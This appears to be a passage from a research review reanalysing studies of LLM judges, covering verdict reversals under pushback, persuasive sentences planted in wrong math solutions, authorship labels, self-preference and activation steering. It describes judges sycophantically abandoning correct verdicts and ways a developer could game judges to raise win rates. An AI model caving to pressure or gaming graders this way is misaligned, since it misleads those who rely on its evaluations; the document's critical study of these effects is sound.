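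Laban and colleagues left out tasks on which a model scored less than 5 points above chance, because changes there would be little more than noise. But when a model is clearly better than chance, even random changes to its answers lower its accuracy, so the 17-point fall in accuracy doesn't show that the remarks pushed models toward wrong answers in particular.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested a situation closer to a judge's. They used multiple-choice questions on which two language models disagreed, balanced so that the model under test had been right about half the time. When a user's follow-up message gave the rival answer with its full reasoning, eight models adopted it 56.1% of the time on average. When the models saw both answers side by side in a new conversation, they chose the rival one 43.6% of the time.

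Most of the 56.1% therefore isn't deference. A model that was wrong half the time should often prefer the rival answer, and these models did so even when nobody objected. Most of the models tested did give way more readily in conversation, which raised the rate by 12.5 points on average (calculated here), though it lowered GPT-4o mini's rate by 8.5 points.

Wording made a bigger difference. The models gave way 84.5% of the time to the bare sentence "The answer should be X", but only 24.1% of the time to a formal message that also gave only the rival answer. Noise can't produce a 60-point gap on the same questions, so the wording had a real effect. Kim and Khashabi credit the casual, assertive style, but the formal message also told the model to take its earlier analysis into account, so the reason for the gap is undetermined.

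### Reversal without steering

Dutta and Moharir included the controls that the earlier experiments lacked. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each compared 100 pairs of answers at temperature 0. The challenges expressed doubt, reported that experts disagreed, or gave reasons for preferring one answer. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts when the challenge opposed the first verdict, and 74% when such a challenge invoked experts. They changed at most 1% in the control conditions, so noise explains almost none of these reversals. The results support the claim that a challenge can overturn an otherwise stable verdict.

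The counterbalanced test described earlier shows whether the judges were following the argument. In its neutral condition, the answer named in the challenge matched the judge's own choice 51.3% of the time and opposed it the other 48.7%.

If the judges had been following the argument, a challenge that opposed the verdict would have reversed it 49% of the time, as in the first test, and one that supported it would have reversed nothing. About 24% of all verdicts would have changed (0.487 × 0.49), all toward the named answer. The judges would have chosen the named answer about 75% of the time instead of 51.3%.

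In fact they changed 19.4% of their verdicts, not far from that prediction, but they chose the named answer only 49.4% of the time. Let a be the reversal rate when the challenge opposed the first verdict and s the rate when it supported it. The published totals give two equations:

0.487a + 0.513s = 0.194

0.487a − 0.513s = −0.018

The first equation adds up all the reversals, and the second gives the net movement toward the named answer. Solving them gives a = 18% and s = 21% (calculated here), so the judges abandoned their verdicts about as often when the challenger agreed with them as when the challenger disagreed. The study counted 116 reversals, which implies about 600 challenges. With that many, chance could easily shift the steering estimate by three or four points, but it could not mask an effect of 24 points, so the claim of steering toward a named answer fails in this experiment.

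So the judges reconsidered their verdicts without following the argument. One possible reason is that the authority challenge includes a line about disagreement among experts. If that line was still there when the message named the answer the judge had already chosen, the judge may have reacted to the disagreement and ignored which answer was named.

However, the two tests gave inconsistent results for the same treatment. A challenge that opposed the first verdict reversed 49% of verdicts in one test and about 18% in the other. Dutta and Moharir don't print the challenges, so a difference in wording could be responsible. Until someone explains the gap, the estimated effect drops to the roughly 20% found in the counterbalanced test.

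A judge with this weakness is still easy to exploit. If a developer's model wins half of its comparisons and the developer objects only to the losses, a reversal rate of 18% raises the model's win rate to 59%, and a rate of 49% raises it to 74.5% (calculated here). This works even if the judge doesn't respond to the direction of an argument, because the developer challenges only the verdicts it wants reversed.

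The study's claim about rankings needs a similar correction. When the challenges opposed every first verdict, six of eight systems changed places. But if a judge reverses 49% of its verdicts regardless of the answers, a system that had won 80% of its comparisons will win about 51%, and one that had won 20% will win about 49% (calculated here), so the systems could end up in almost any order. The ranking effect was smaller in the counterbalanced test, where the pooled ranking of six systems did not change, although up to three of them moved under a single type of challenge.

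Dutta and Moharir also report that explanations given after a reversal shared little wording with the original ones, which they interpret as rationalization. But a judge that now prefers the other answer has to give different reasons whether it is rationalizing or has genuinely revised its assessment, so this finding doesn't establish which occurred.

### Nine frontier judges under sustained pressure

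*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, covers much newer models. Nine judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, performed 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a reply was safe or whether a machine had written a text. Half the tasks used two categories and half used a five-point scale, where a change generally had to be at least two points to count.

The judges changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts in three kinds of rerun: an identical repeat, a repeat with a random string added to the instructions, and a repeat with the order of two opposing arguments swapped. The reported rates of changed verdicts were 25% to 71% under scripted pressure and 62% to 91% under an adaptive persuader, a language model that read the conversation and wrote each new objection.

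The study presents these figures as ranges across models, but they match the spread across tasks. On the two-category tasks, the strongest scripted pressure changed an average of 25.1% to 70.7% of verdicts, depending on the task. Individual judges could be much steadier. Grok 4.1 Reasoning changed an average of 18.8% of its verdicts across all six kinds of pressure.

Every rate counts changes from a single first verdict, so some changes could be returns from an unusual verdict to the judge's normal one. The rerun rates of 2% to 9% count changes from the same verdict, so they already include such returns and are a fair first estimate of the noise. GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts after one scripted challenge and about 5% in reruns, so noise explains only a small part of its changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7% after one challenge and about 6% in reruns, which is barely above noise (both rerun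 averages calculated here).

A rerun is a poor control for ten rounds of conversation, though. The mildest form of pressure is a better one. It was the message "Are you sure about that assessment? Please reconsider carefully," repeated up to ten times. The message isn't neutral, because it hints at doubt, but it contains no argument and doesn't propose an answer.

| Pressure | Two categories, round 1 | Two categories, round 10 | Five-point scale, round 1 | Five-point scale, round 10 |
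|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert's opinion with an argument | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Three reviewers who all disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Mixture of the four | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

In the first round, the two scripted arguments, a counterargument and an expert's opinion, had an effect of their own of only 5 to 8 points. After ten rounds, they had changed no more verdicts than the bare question, apart from a difference of 0.4 points on the five-point scale. An argument seems to speed up some reversals that repeated questioning would produce anyway.

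The invented reviewers and the adaptive persuader both changed more verdicts than the bare question did. By round ten, the percentage of verdicts changed was 17 points higher with the reviewers than with the bare question when there were two categories, and 27 points higher on the five-point scale. For the persuader, the differences were 28 and 32 points (calculated here).

They are still much smaller than 62% to 91%. One appendix counts a success when at least one of three persuader models changes the verdict, while another describes an average over the three. The first definition fits the headline figures better, because they average 73% across tasks, well above the round-ten rates in the table. The matching control would therefore also need three attempts. For a single persuader, the headline rate falls to about half of all verdicts.

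The choice of items also raised the rates. The researchers deliberately picked borderline cases, such as replies that complied with a deceptive request, and such cases increase both noise and real susceptibility. Regression to the mean isn't the problem here, because they chose most of these cases using the data sets' own labels rather than the judges' scores.

The researchers checked this by repeating one safety task with 100 unfiltered items. Under scripted pressure, the rates fell from 17.9–29.0% to 12.4–19.6%, a relative drop of 30% to 44% depending on the type of pressure (calculated here). The adaptive persuader's rate hardly changed, at 70.3% compared with 69.7%. Scripted pressure therefore has a smaller effect on ordinary items, but how much smaller is uncertain, because without a rerun rate for the unfiltered items, there is no way to tell how much of the drop was noise.

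Uncertainty about the right answer isn't the whole explanation either. In one safety data set, three human annotators were unanimous on some items and split on others. The invented reviewers led judges to change 37.0% of two-category verdicts on the split items and 26.6% on the unanimous ones.

*Jagged Judges* has no counterbalanced condition, so whether the persuader steered the judges or merely unsettled them is undetermined.

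Over ten rounds, a judge can also change its verdict and later return to the original. When Dutta and Moharir challenged 59 verdicts three times in a row, 10.2% differed from the original after the expression of doubt, 39.0% after the appeal to experts and 18.6% after the reasons. Counting every verdict that changed at any point would give 27 of 59, or 46%, more than twice the share that differed at the end. *Jagged Judges* avoids this inflation under scripted pressure by using the verdict from the final round.

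### Instability, assertion and social pressure

A message such as "three experts say the answer is B" combines a request for a second answer, extra text, a claim and an attribution to people. Hu and Qu separated these elements. In their experiment, described earlier, six small open models lost 10.3% of their correct answers after a plain request to double-check, 66.5% after six lines that repeated a wrong answer without naming a speaker, and 79.4% when the wrong answer was attributed to a panel of expert professors.

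The study also tested the same texts with the correct answer in place of the wrong one. This is a valuable control because the form of the text stays the same and only the answer it points to changes.

| Who gives the answer | Correct answers lost, text names a wrong answer | Correct answers lost, text names the correct answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 66.5% | 25.7% | 40.8 points |
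| Numbered people | 57.4% | 24.8% | 32.6 points |
| Named peers | 66.8% | 16.2% | 50.6 points |
| Expert panel | 79.4% | 15.7% | 63.7 points |

The models abandoned a quarter of their correct answers after reading six times that those answers were correct. No account of conformity predicts this, so "instability" is a better description. The differences in the last column (calculated here) measure how much the answer named in the text affects the models' choices, and the effect is strong in every row.

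Of the 79.4% loss under expert pressure, about 10 points come from asking again, 15 from inserting lines that name an answer (right or wrong), 41 from naming the wrong answer instead of the correct one, and 13 from attributing that wrong answer to experts (calculated here). The breakdown depends on the order of subtraction. Measured as steering, the expert panel adds 23 points to the bare assertion rather than 13, because the models also keep more correct answers when the panel names the correct one.

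Even the last 13 points may not reflect social influence. The same wrong answer produced a loss of 80.4% when it appeared in a "retrieved reference" that mentioned no person. Attributing the answer to numbered people had less influence than attributing it to no one. When two of the models answered without seeing the options, the expert panel added only 2.1 points. Hu and Qu conclude that models respond to whatever reads as evidence, and that most apparent conformity needs no speaker. These results support their claim about the speaker. Deference to a group accounts for at most the increase from the expert panel, whereas the older interpretation attributed the whole revision rate to it.

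The bare assertion overturned 52% to 70% of the answers to which a model had first given a probability above 99%, so close calls don't explain its effect. Using the wrong answer that the model found most plausible added little to the effect, since a wrong answer picked at random still produced a loss of 60.7%.

These were older models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and they were answering questions rather than judging. The loss under a bare assertion ranged from 42.0% for Gemma 2 9B to 91.8% for the largest Qwen model, so the average describes none of them well, even though all are small. Applying the 66.5% to a current frontier judge would be a guess.

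Huang and Zhang provide better evidence on frontier models, because they subtracted the changes that occurred in the same conversations without pushback. When a user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion about the moral stories, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control, and Claude Sonnet 5 changed it 25.5 points more often. The increase was only 2.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and close to zero for Claude Opus 5. Even on stories where all 21 of its earlier samples had agreed, Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 17.5 points more often than in the control. After this correction, the results still support the claim that some frontier models give way to a contrary opinion while others mostly don't.

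The models ranked differently under a different kind of challenge. When the user mildly questioned the answer without stating an opinion, GPT-5 mini moved by 4.7 points and Sonnet 5 by 4.0, but Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 21.7. Across ten models, the average correlation between the rankings under opinions and civil objections was −0.01. A single score for how easily a model gives way therefore depends heavily on the kind of challenge used.

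The same distinction undermines a finding from SycEval, a 2025 benchmark of sycophancy. It reported that models gave way more often when the user objected before they answered than afterwards (61.75% versus 56.52% on mathematics questions), and attributed the difference to timing. Gupta and colleagues noticed that at the two weakest of its four levels of objection, only the earlier objection named an answer, so they added a later objection that did too.

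Across five combinations of model and task, naming an answer in the objection raised the share of replies that matched it by 14.1 to 48.9 points. Part of that rise may be mechanical, since a model that is told only that it is wrong has to guess which answer the user has in mind. When both the earlier and later objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five combinations. Earlier objections therefore don't work better as a general rule. It is unclear whether they do for the proprietary models that SycEval tested, because Gupta and colleagues used small open models.

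### When is a reversal harmful?

In a choice between two options, every reversal of a correct verdict is harmful and every reversal of a wrong one is a correction. If a challenge reversed verdicts at random, the harmful share of reversals would simply equal the judge's initial accuracy. Write A for that accuracy, R for the reversal rate among correct verdicts and W for the rate among wrong ones. Then:

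harmful share = A × R / (A × R + (1 − A) × W)

When R and W are equal, the harmful share equals A. A harmful share above one half shows that accuracy fell, but only a share above A shows that the challenge overturned correct verdicts more readily than wrong ones.

Dutta and Moharir published all the figures needed to check whether challenges especially affect correct verdicts. Their judges initially agreed with human preferences on 68% of labelled pairs. The challenges reversed 45% of these correct verdicts and 54% of the incorrect ones. Correct verdicts made up 64% of the reversals, slightly less than the 68% expected if reversals were random. Accuracy would still fall from 68% to about 55% (calculated here), because the judges started with more correct verdicts than incorrect ones. The challenges therefore did damage, but they were not especially effective against correct verdicts.

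In the counterbalanced test, challenges that invoked experts reversed 31.7% of verdicts, and agreement with people fell from 63.7% to 60.5%. Random reversals at that rate would have lowered agreement to about 55% (calculated here, assuming the same reversal rate on the labelled pairs). The smaller drop doesn't prove good judgment, since wrong verdicts are more often close calls and close calls are easier to overturn.

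*Jagged Judges* makes the broadest claim, that pressure which changes a verdict "is almost always net-corrupting". Between 56% and 63% of changes moved away from the correct label under the first five kinds of pressure, and 70% did under the adaptive persuader. The study tested whether corrections were significantly more common than harmful changes, which sets the baseline at 50%. With two categories, the appropriate baseline is the judges' initial accuracy on the same items, because changes unrelated to correctness would be harmful at that rate. If 60% of changes are harmful, that is worse than chance when initial accuracy is below 60% and better than chance when it is above.

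| Initial accuracy | Harmful share if reversals are random | What an observed share of 60% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Correct verdicts reversed 1.5 times as often as wrong ones |
| 60% | 60% | Both reversed equally often |
| 75% | 75% | Wrong verdicts reversed twice as often as correct ones |

Accuracy does fall in all three cases, as the study claims. If 26.7% of verdicts change and 60% of those changes are harmful, the judge's accuracy falls by about 5 points (calculated here). The study also concludes that sycophancy overpowers accurate reassessment, but we can't determine whether that is true without knowing the initial accuracy.

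The higher harmful share under the adaptive persuader is not clear evidence that it misleads judges more, either. Weak pressure mostly overturns uncertain verdicts, which are disproportionately wrong. As pressure grows, it overturns nearly everything, and the harmful share rises toward the initial accuracy. Kim and Khashabi's results show this pattern. Their models started out right about half the time, and the harmful share was 34% for the formal message with only an answer, 41% for the full rebuttal and 45% for "The answer should be X" (calculated here, treating the questions as evenly split).

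Their figures also show that, compared with the formal message, the most effective one raised the adoption rate by almost as much when the model had been right (59 points) as when it had been wrong (61 points; both calculated here). Most of the reversals were improvements only because half of the starting answers were wrong. If the same models had started with 80% of their answers right, 73% of the reversals after the full rebuttal would have been harmful, instead of 41%.

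The baseline also matters for other directions of change. *Jagged Judges* reports that reversals with two categories leaned toward the stricter verdict, such as "unsafe", and offers an explanation based on how the two scales work. But a two-category reversal can be toward "unsafe" only if the first verdict was "safe". A judge that started with mostly lenient verdicts would show mostly strict reversals under any pressure, so this claim is undetermined too.

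Some benchmarks count every change as a fault, which leaves the question unanswered. *FIGS* (2026) points out that SycEval's overall sycophancy rate includes changes from wrong to right, even when the user's objection was valid. A model that corrected all its mistakes and kept all its correct answers would still receive a sycophancy score above zero.

Even separate rates for right and wrong answers don't show how a model reached its new answer. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that one model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any calculation. Including a worked solution in the model's earlier reply could keep it from changing a wrong answer as well as a correct one.

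## Do the effects of persuasive wording, labels and self-authorship survive correction?

Most effects of persuasive wording, labels and self-authorship survive correction, but they are often much smaller than the headline figures. Regression to the mean is less of a problem here than in experiments that challenge a judge after its verdict. The judge scores each item with and without a cue, and researchers don't select items by their first score, so regression doesn't bias the average difference.

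Noise can still distort the conclusions researchers draw from the differences. Suppose a researcher adds a useless sentence to the answers in 24 data sets. The average score will rise in about 12 of them by chance. If the researcher counts every rise as a successful manipulation, the success rate will be about 50%, and averaging only the rises will show a positive effect. Selecting the items whose scores moved most also lets noise bias the result.

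### A judge's preference for its own answers

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favor its own answers. A strong model's answers may be better than its rivals', so recent studies have looked at questions where the judge's own answer was wrong and a rival's was right. Even then, a vote for its own answer may not be bias, because a model that can't solve a problem often can't recognize the solution either, and it might have voted for another model's wrong answer too.

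*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reproduced four earlier studies with 16 models on nine data sets, and used the matched substitutes described earlier to calculate an excess:

excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

Qwen2.5 72B, for example, picked its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and other models' wrong answers 42.7% of the time, a difference of 19.3 percentage points. The study used the probabilities that the judge assigned to each verdict, which avoids the noise from sampling verdicts.

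The table shows this report's averages of the published results for each kind of task. For tasks with no strictly right answer, "wrong" means that other language models judged the answer worse than the competing answer.

| Task | Judges tested | Picked own wrong answer | Excess over substitutes | Still significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 32.9% | −2.5 points | 1 |
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 8 | 38.4% | 6.6 points | 5 |
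| Translation | 3 | 32.2% | 4.8 points | 3 |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 35.0% | 11.0 points | 3 |
| Mathematics | 11 | 39.4% | 2.0 points | 2 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 11 | 49.1% | 6.9 points | 7 |
| Programming | 11 | 32.7% | 4.4 points | 7 |
| News summaries (two data sets) | 2 | 48.3% | −20.7 points | 0 |

In the paper's full results, 28 of 54 combinations of judge and data set (52%) stay significant and 26 lose significance. The 89.6% in the abstract is the average share of the original measure that disappears when the substitutes are subtracted, although the abstract can be read as meaning that the significant results cover 89.6% of all self-preference. The paper's conclusion accordingly gives the remainder as 10.4%. The 89.6% matches the average over the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries. Including the other four raises it to 93.5% (calculated here).

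Even so, 89.6% is a misleading measure of how much of the bias in the earlier studies was spurious, because an unbiased judge wouldn't score zero on their measure. A judge that tossed a coin would pick its own wrong answer half the time and appear to have a self-preference of 50%. The excess in percentage points is more informative. It averages 10 points among the 28 significant results and ranges from 1 to 23. Some of the 28 could be false positives, since the study ran 54 tests, but by this report's calculation 19 would pass even a strict Bonferroni correction. The excess was often greater in larger models. On MMLU, it grew for Qwen2.5 from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion.

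The paper attributes the part that disappeared to the judges' uncertainty. Judges were about as undecided over other models' wrong answers as over their own (correlation 0.85), which fits that explanation. But the substitutes remove anything that two wrong answers have in common, including a mistake that the judge confidently believes, so "poor judging" would be a safer description than "uncertainty".

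Regression to the mean may explain some of what remains. On AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness, a majority vote of three language models decided which answer was worse. Those votes are noisy, so some of the rejected answers were good, and a strong model will have more such answers than a weak one. If the judge is stronger than the models that supplied the substitutes, its rejected answers will be better than theirs on average. On these three tasks, 11 of 14 results stayed significant, compared with 17 of 36 on tasks with checkable answers. However, the judges and the models that supplied the substitutes had similar overall success rates, which limits how much regression to the mean can explain.

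Self-preference therefore shrinks after correction. It doesn't hold up for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on news summaries, because both preferred other models' inferior summaries to their own. An earlier claim that judges show less self-preference when they reason before voting is unsettled, because with the substitutes as a baseline, reasoning reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others.

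### Self-authorship without the writing

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the test in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each put together 30 sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. Each model then scored all 300 sets three times on a seven-point scale, without knowing which model had chosen them.

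Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average score than other models' sets. The gaps ranged from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for a small Qwen model. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's sets highly. After adjustment for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's choices, the average self-preference among eight judges was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06).

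That estimate leaves out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost every set one of two adjacent scores. When they are included, self-preference is 0.18 points and significant. A judge that barely distinguishes between sets can produce this result without favoritism, like the reviewer in the earlier example who gave every paper the same mark. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges but let self-preference vary by judge, average self-preference was no longer significant.

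On average, judges in this experiment did not favor their own choices. Individual judges varied, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the criterion, so some may favor their own choices while others mark them down. The result doesn't rule out the 10-point excess in ordinary answers, because a judge has much less to recognize in a list of story ingredients than in a page of its own prose.

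### Telling a judge who wrote something

Chae and colleagues then labelled each set, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or as chosen by "another language model". Each judge scored 40 pairs of sets, with one set in each pair chosen by the judge and the other by another model. The judge had given the two sets about equal scores without labels, and it now scored each set three times under each label.

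The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of who had actually chosen the set. The actual source changed scores by only 0.02 points. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, by 0.19 to 0.65 points. If labels had no effect, all ten judges would shift in the same direction about once in 500 experiments (both calculated here).

Regression to the mean can't produce that difference, because the same sets appear under both labels. It could affect a second claim, that judges both reward their own work and punish others' work. Compared with the unlabelled scores, the "own" label raised scores by 0.15 points on average and the "other" label lowered them by 0.28 (calculated here). But the researchers had used those unlabelled scores to choose the pairs, and they had no neutral label for measuring the effect of adding any label at all. Llama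 4 Maverick, for example, gave lower scores under both labels.

A smaller effect also appeared when the judges scored research proposals on a ten-point scale. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The effect of the label survives correction, but it is less clear whether the judges were favoring work because they thought it was their own. Only one of the labels mentions a language model, and a judge might mark down anything described as machine-made. A third label naming a human or an unspecified source would help to separate the two explanations.

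### When a meaningless label works almost as well

*Faithful or Fabricated?* tested correct and placebo labels on five small open models, which compared nearly equal summaries 1,000 times in each condition. The correct labels named the kind of system that had written each summary, and the placebo labels were credible-looking badges that carried no information. The table shows how often each model chose the first summary with the standard prompt.

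| Judge | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Correct labels moved the judges' choices by an average of 42 percentage points, ignoring direction, and placebo labels moved them by 34 (calculated for this report). So for four of the five judges, placebo labels, which carried no information, produced much of the shift that might otherwise look like trust in language models' summaries.

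The swapped labels seem to support the same conclusion. A judge that followed the meaning of the labels should have changed sides after the swap, and none did. But the paper is inconsistent about which summary carried which label in this condition, so the placebo results are the stronger evidence.

The study ran each condition once at temperature 0 and gives no confidence intervals, but sampling error with 1,000 comparisons is far too small to explain shifts of this size. The choice of items matters more, because the labels were affecting verdicts on pairs that were very close in quality. Of 100 pairs checked by two people, one called 94 ties and the other 92, while the standard prompt never led to a tie. When both summaries were identical and the judges could declare a tie, they did so at least 97.6% of the time despite the labels.

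A prompt that made judges write down evidence before scoring almost eliminated the effect of labels. It also led them to call 82% to 94% of the pairs ties. A tie was the right answer for most of these pairs, but the prompt might also make judges miss real differences. The study's test with clearly better summaries can't rule this out, because the prompt used in that test isn't specified.

The finding that labels can change verdicts survives correction, but most of these judges do not respond mainly to the labels' meaning. Chae and colleagues compared two labels of the same form, so any general effect of labelling cancels out of their result.

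Data from *Inside the Unfair Judge* can be used to separate the effect of a cue's presence from the effect of its meaning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4,500 answers from 1 to 10, with and without notes about earlier reviewers. A note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered its score by 1.56 points. A note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score, by 0.46. Mentioning reviewers at all therefore lowered the score by about 1.0 point, and the direction of their opinion moved it by about 0.55 either way (calculated here).

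### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to mathematics solutions that contained deliberate mistakes. The sentences used seven techniques, such as flattery or the claim that an expert had checked the solution. Another technique, "consistency", was to tell the judge that it had approved similar reasoning before. Fourteen judges scored up to 100 solutions from each of six benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 5.

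The abstract reports that persuasion raised scores "by up to 8% on average". The largest rise in the results for four judges is 8.0%, which was for one judge and one technique on the 40 problems of one benchmark. The paper also averages the change for each technique, but only over the comparisons in which scores rose. The averages in the last column of the table, calculated here, include all 24 comparisons for those four judges.

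| Technique | Comparisons with a rise, out of 24 | Average of the rises | Average of all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 22 | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | 23 | +2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | 20 | +2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | 18 | +2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | +1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | 11 | +1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | 7 | +0.89% | −1.0% |

Overall, scores rose by an average of 1.1%. Consistency, the most effective technique, added about 0.12 points on the five-point scale. Flattery had almost no effect, and claiming that most people agreed or asking for sympathy lowered scores slightly. The plea for sympathy included an admission that the solution might have limitations, so a lower score is reasonable. GPT-4o's scores fell by an average of 0.7% across the seven techniques. All these figures are calculated here from the published results.

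The GPT judges scored each version three times and the open-model judges scored it once, all at temperature 0. The study did not test a neutral sentence of the same length, so some of the rise could come from adding text of any kind. Added text alone can't explain the 4-point gap between consistency and pity, since both added text to the same solutions. Small effects are less certain, because when the researchers repeated two benchmarks at a judge's default temperature, the estimated effects changed by 2.6 percentage points on average (calculated here), more than most of the effects in the table.

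The effects of persuasive wording shrink after correction. Appeals to consistency and reciprocity still have effects of 2% to 3%, but the upward effects of appeals to majority and pity do not survive. The claim that all 14 judges are vulnerable is undetermined, because it relies on counting score increases, and a judge with no weakness would show increases about half the time. The finding that larger models are no safer relies on the same counts.

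Combining two techniques had a larger effect on Qwen2.5 14B. The best pair, consistency and identity, raised scores by an average of 7.8% across the benchmarks, compared with 2.4% and 1.5% when each was used alone (calculated here). The paper reports only the ten best of 21 pairs, so the winner's curse probably inflates the top figure. But even the tenth-best pair averaged 5.5%, so selecting the top pair can't explain most of the effect.

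Even without persuasion, GPT-4o gave these wrong solutions an average of about 3 out of 5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them more than 4. Some partial credit may be fair, but this leniency is a larger problem than persuasion because a student with a wrong answer would gain far more from it than from a persuasive sentence.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* tested seven judges and had a similar problem with its averages. Its average for favorable cues covers five types of cue and omits two that lowered scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, including all seven types reduces the average gain from 0.23 points to 0.07 (calculated here). But one favorable cue, the sentence about careful revision quoted in this topic's first example, raised that judge's scores by 0.78 points.

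Unfavorable cues had much clearer effects, lowering average scores by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3 14B). The study scored every answer with every cue, so selection can't explain the drops. These effects survive correction, but their exact size is uncertain because the study didn't test the effect of adding a neutral sentence.

### When the judge already has an opinion

In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a bias that occurs without an added cue. They assembled 27,756 persuasive arguments for and against subjective, harmful and false claims, and told judges to rate only the rhetoric. Bare assertions that matched a model's trained beliefs scored higher than well-made arguments against those beliefs. They found similar problems in essay grading and debate judging.

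Some of the comparisons used pairs of texts that differed only in the subject of the claim. This controls strongly for wording, and random noise would not consistently favor one side. But changing the subject can change the strength of an argument. "Doctors recommend it" is a better reason to exercise than to smoke, even though the sentence is the same. A judge that rates the two differently may be assessing how persuasive the argument would be to a real audience.

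Zahraei and colleagues attribute 88% of the failures to ratings inflated by a model's beliefs. That percentage is a share of the failures, so it doesn't measure how often ratings change or by how much. It is credible that models consistently favor claims that match their trained beliefs, but the size of this effect after correction is unknown. Measuring it would require comparing the average rating gap between matched claims with the gap between two ratings of the same claim.

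### Measuring bias and noise in the same judges

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) measured both the effects of cues and how often two identical runs agreed. Its judges compared 5,352 pairs of programs, program repairs or software tests, in which one answer was known to be correct. The researchers added a note that described the first answer in one way and the second in another, such as "confident" and "hesitant". They ran each comparison with the correct answer in each position.

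The cue always described the first answer, so comparing the two orders separates how much the cue steered the judge from how accurate the judge was. If A is the accuracy when the correct answer comes first and B the accuracy when it comes second, the judge chooses the first answer in (A + 1 − B) / 2 of comparisons, and its overall accuracy is (A + B) / 2. Both formulas assume equal numbers of verdicts in the two orders. The table shows this report's calculations for the code-generation task under that assumption.

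| Description of the first answer | Coder 3B: chose first | Accuracy | Reruns disagree | Qwen3 4B: chose first | Accuracy | Reruns disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 53% | 41% | 46% | 71% | 16% |
| Confident tone | 92% | 50% | 14% | 55% | 72% | 16% |
| Refined version | 85% | 52% | 23% | 56% | 71% | 17% |
| Long and detailed | 29% | 51% | 34% | 39% | 69% | 16% |

Qwen2.5 Coder 3B could hardly tell the programs apart, so it mostly followed the note. The note about tone made its verdicts much more repeatable but no better. A judge that ignored the programs and chose the first answer with 92% probability would disagree with itself on about 15% of reruns (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), and Qwen disagreed with itself on 14%.

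With the confident note, Qwen3 4B's accuracy rose by 9 points when the correct answer came first and fell by 9 points when it came second. Testing only with the correct answer first would have suggested that the note improved the judge.

The steering effect survives in both judges. Noise would not systematically favor the first answer, and added text alone can't explain the effect because notes of the same form moved choices in opposite directions. The size of the effect is less certain for Qwen3 4B. Zhao and colleagues report that a general-purpose Qwen judge gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs, and the notes may have changed which comparisons produced a usable verdict.

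The results for a third judge, an OpenAI GPT model, cannot be used as independent evidence. In all 12 conditions, its overall accuracy is higher than Qwen3 4B's by exactly 12.48 points for code generation, 8.50 for repairs and 19.03 for tests (calculated here). Two models tested separately would not produce such a pattern. It is therefore unknown whether these notes steer larger commercial judges.

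### Evidence from inside the judge

*Inside the Unfair Judge* also looked for the cause of biased scores in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The activations at one layer form a vector. The researchers compared the vectors for the same answer with and without a cue, and estimated the direction in which the cue typically moved them. They did this for three open models, with most of the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B.

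They then added the direction for an unfavorable cue to the model's activations for an answer without the cue, which lowered the answer's score as the cue itself would. Subtracting the direction when the cue was present brought the score back close to normal. Random directions of the same length had an effect at most a tenth as large, so disturbing the model was not enough to produce these changes.

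The researchers estimated the directions from answers chosen because their scores had changed by at least two points in the expected direction, which favors changes caused by chance. If chance alone had caused the changes, a direction estimated from some answers would not control the scores of others. But the correction kept at least 80% of its effect on answers the researchers had held back.

The direction could still represent low scores in general instead of one particular bias. To check, the researchers swapped the directions for different cues. The wrong cue's direction had less than half the effect of the right one, but about three to four times that of a random direction, so the cues seem to share part of their mechanism. The comparison probably favors the right direction, because the researchers had tuned the layer and the strength of the change for it. They also caution that controlling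 scores this way doesn't prove that the cue normally works through the same mechanism.

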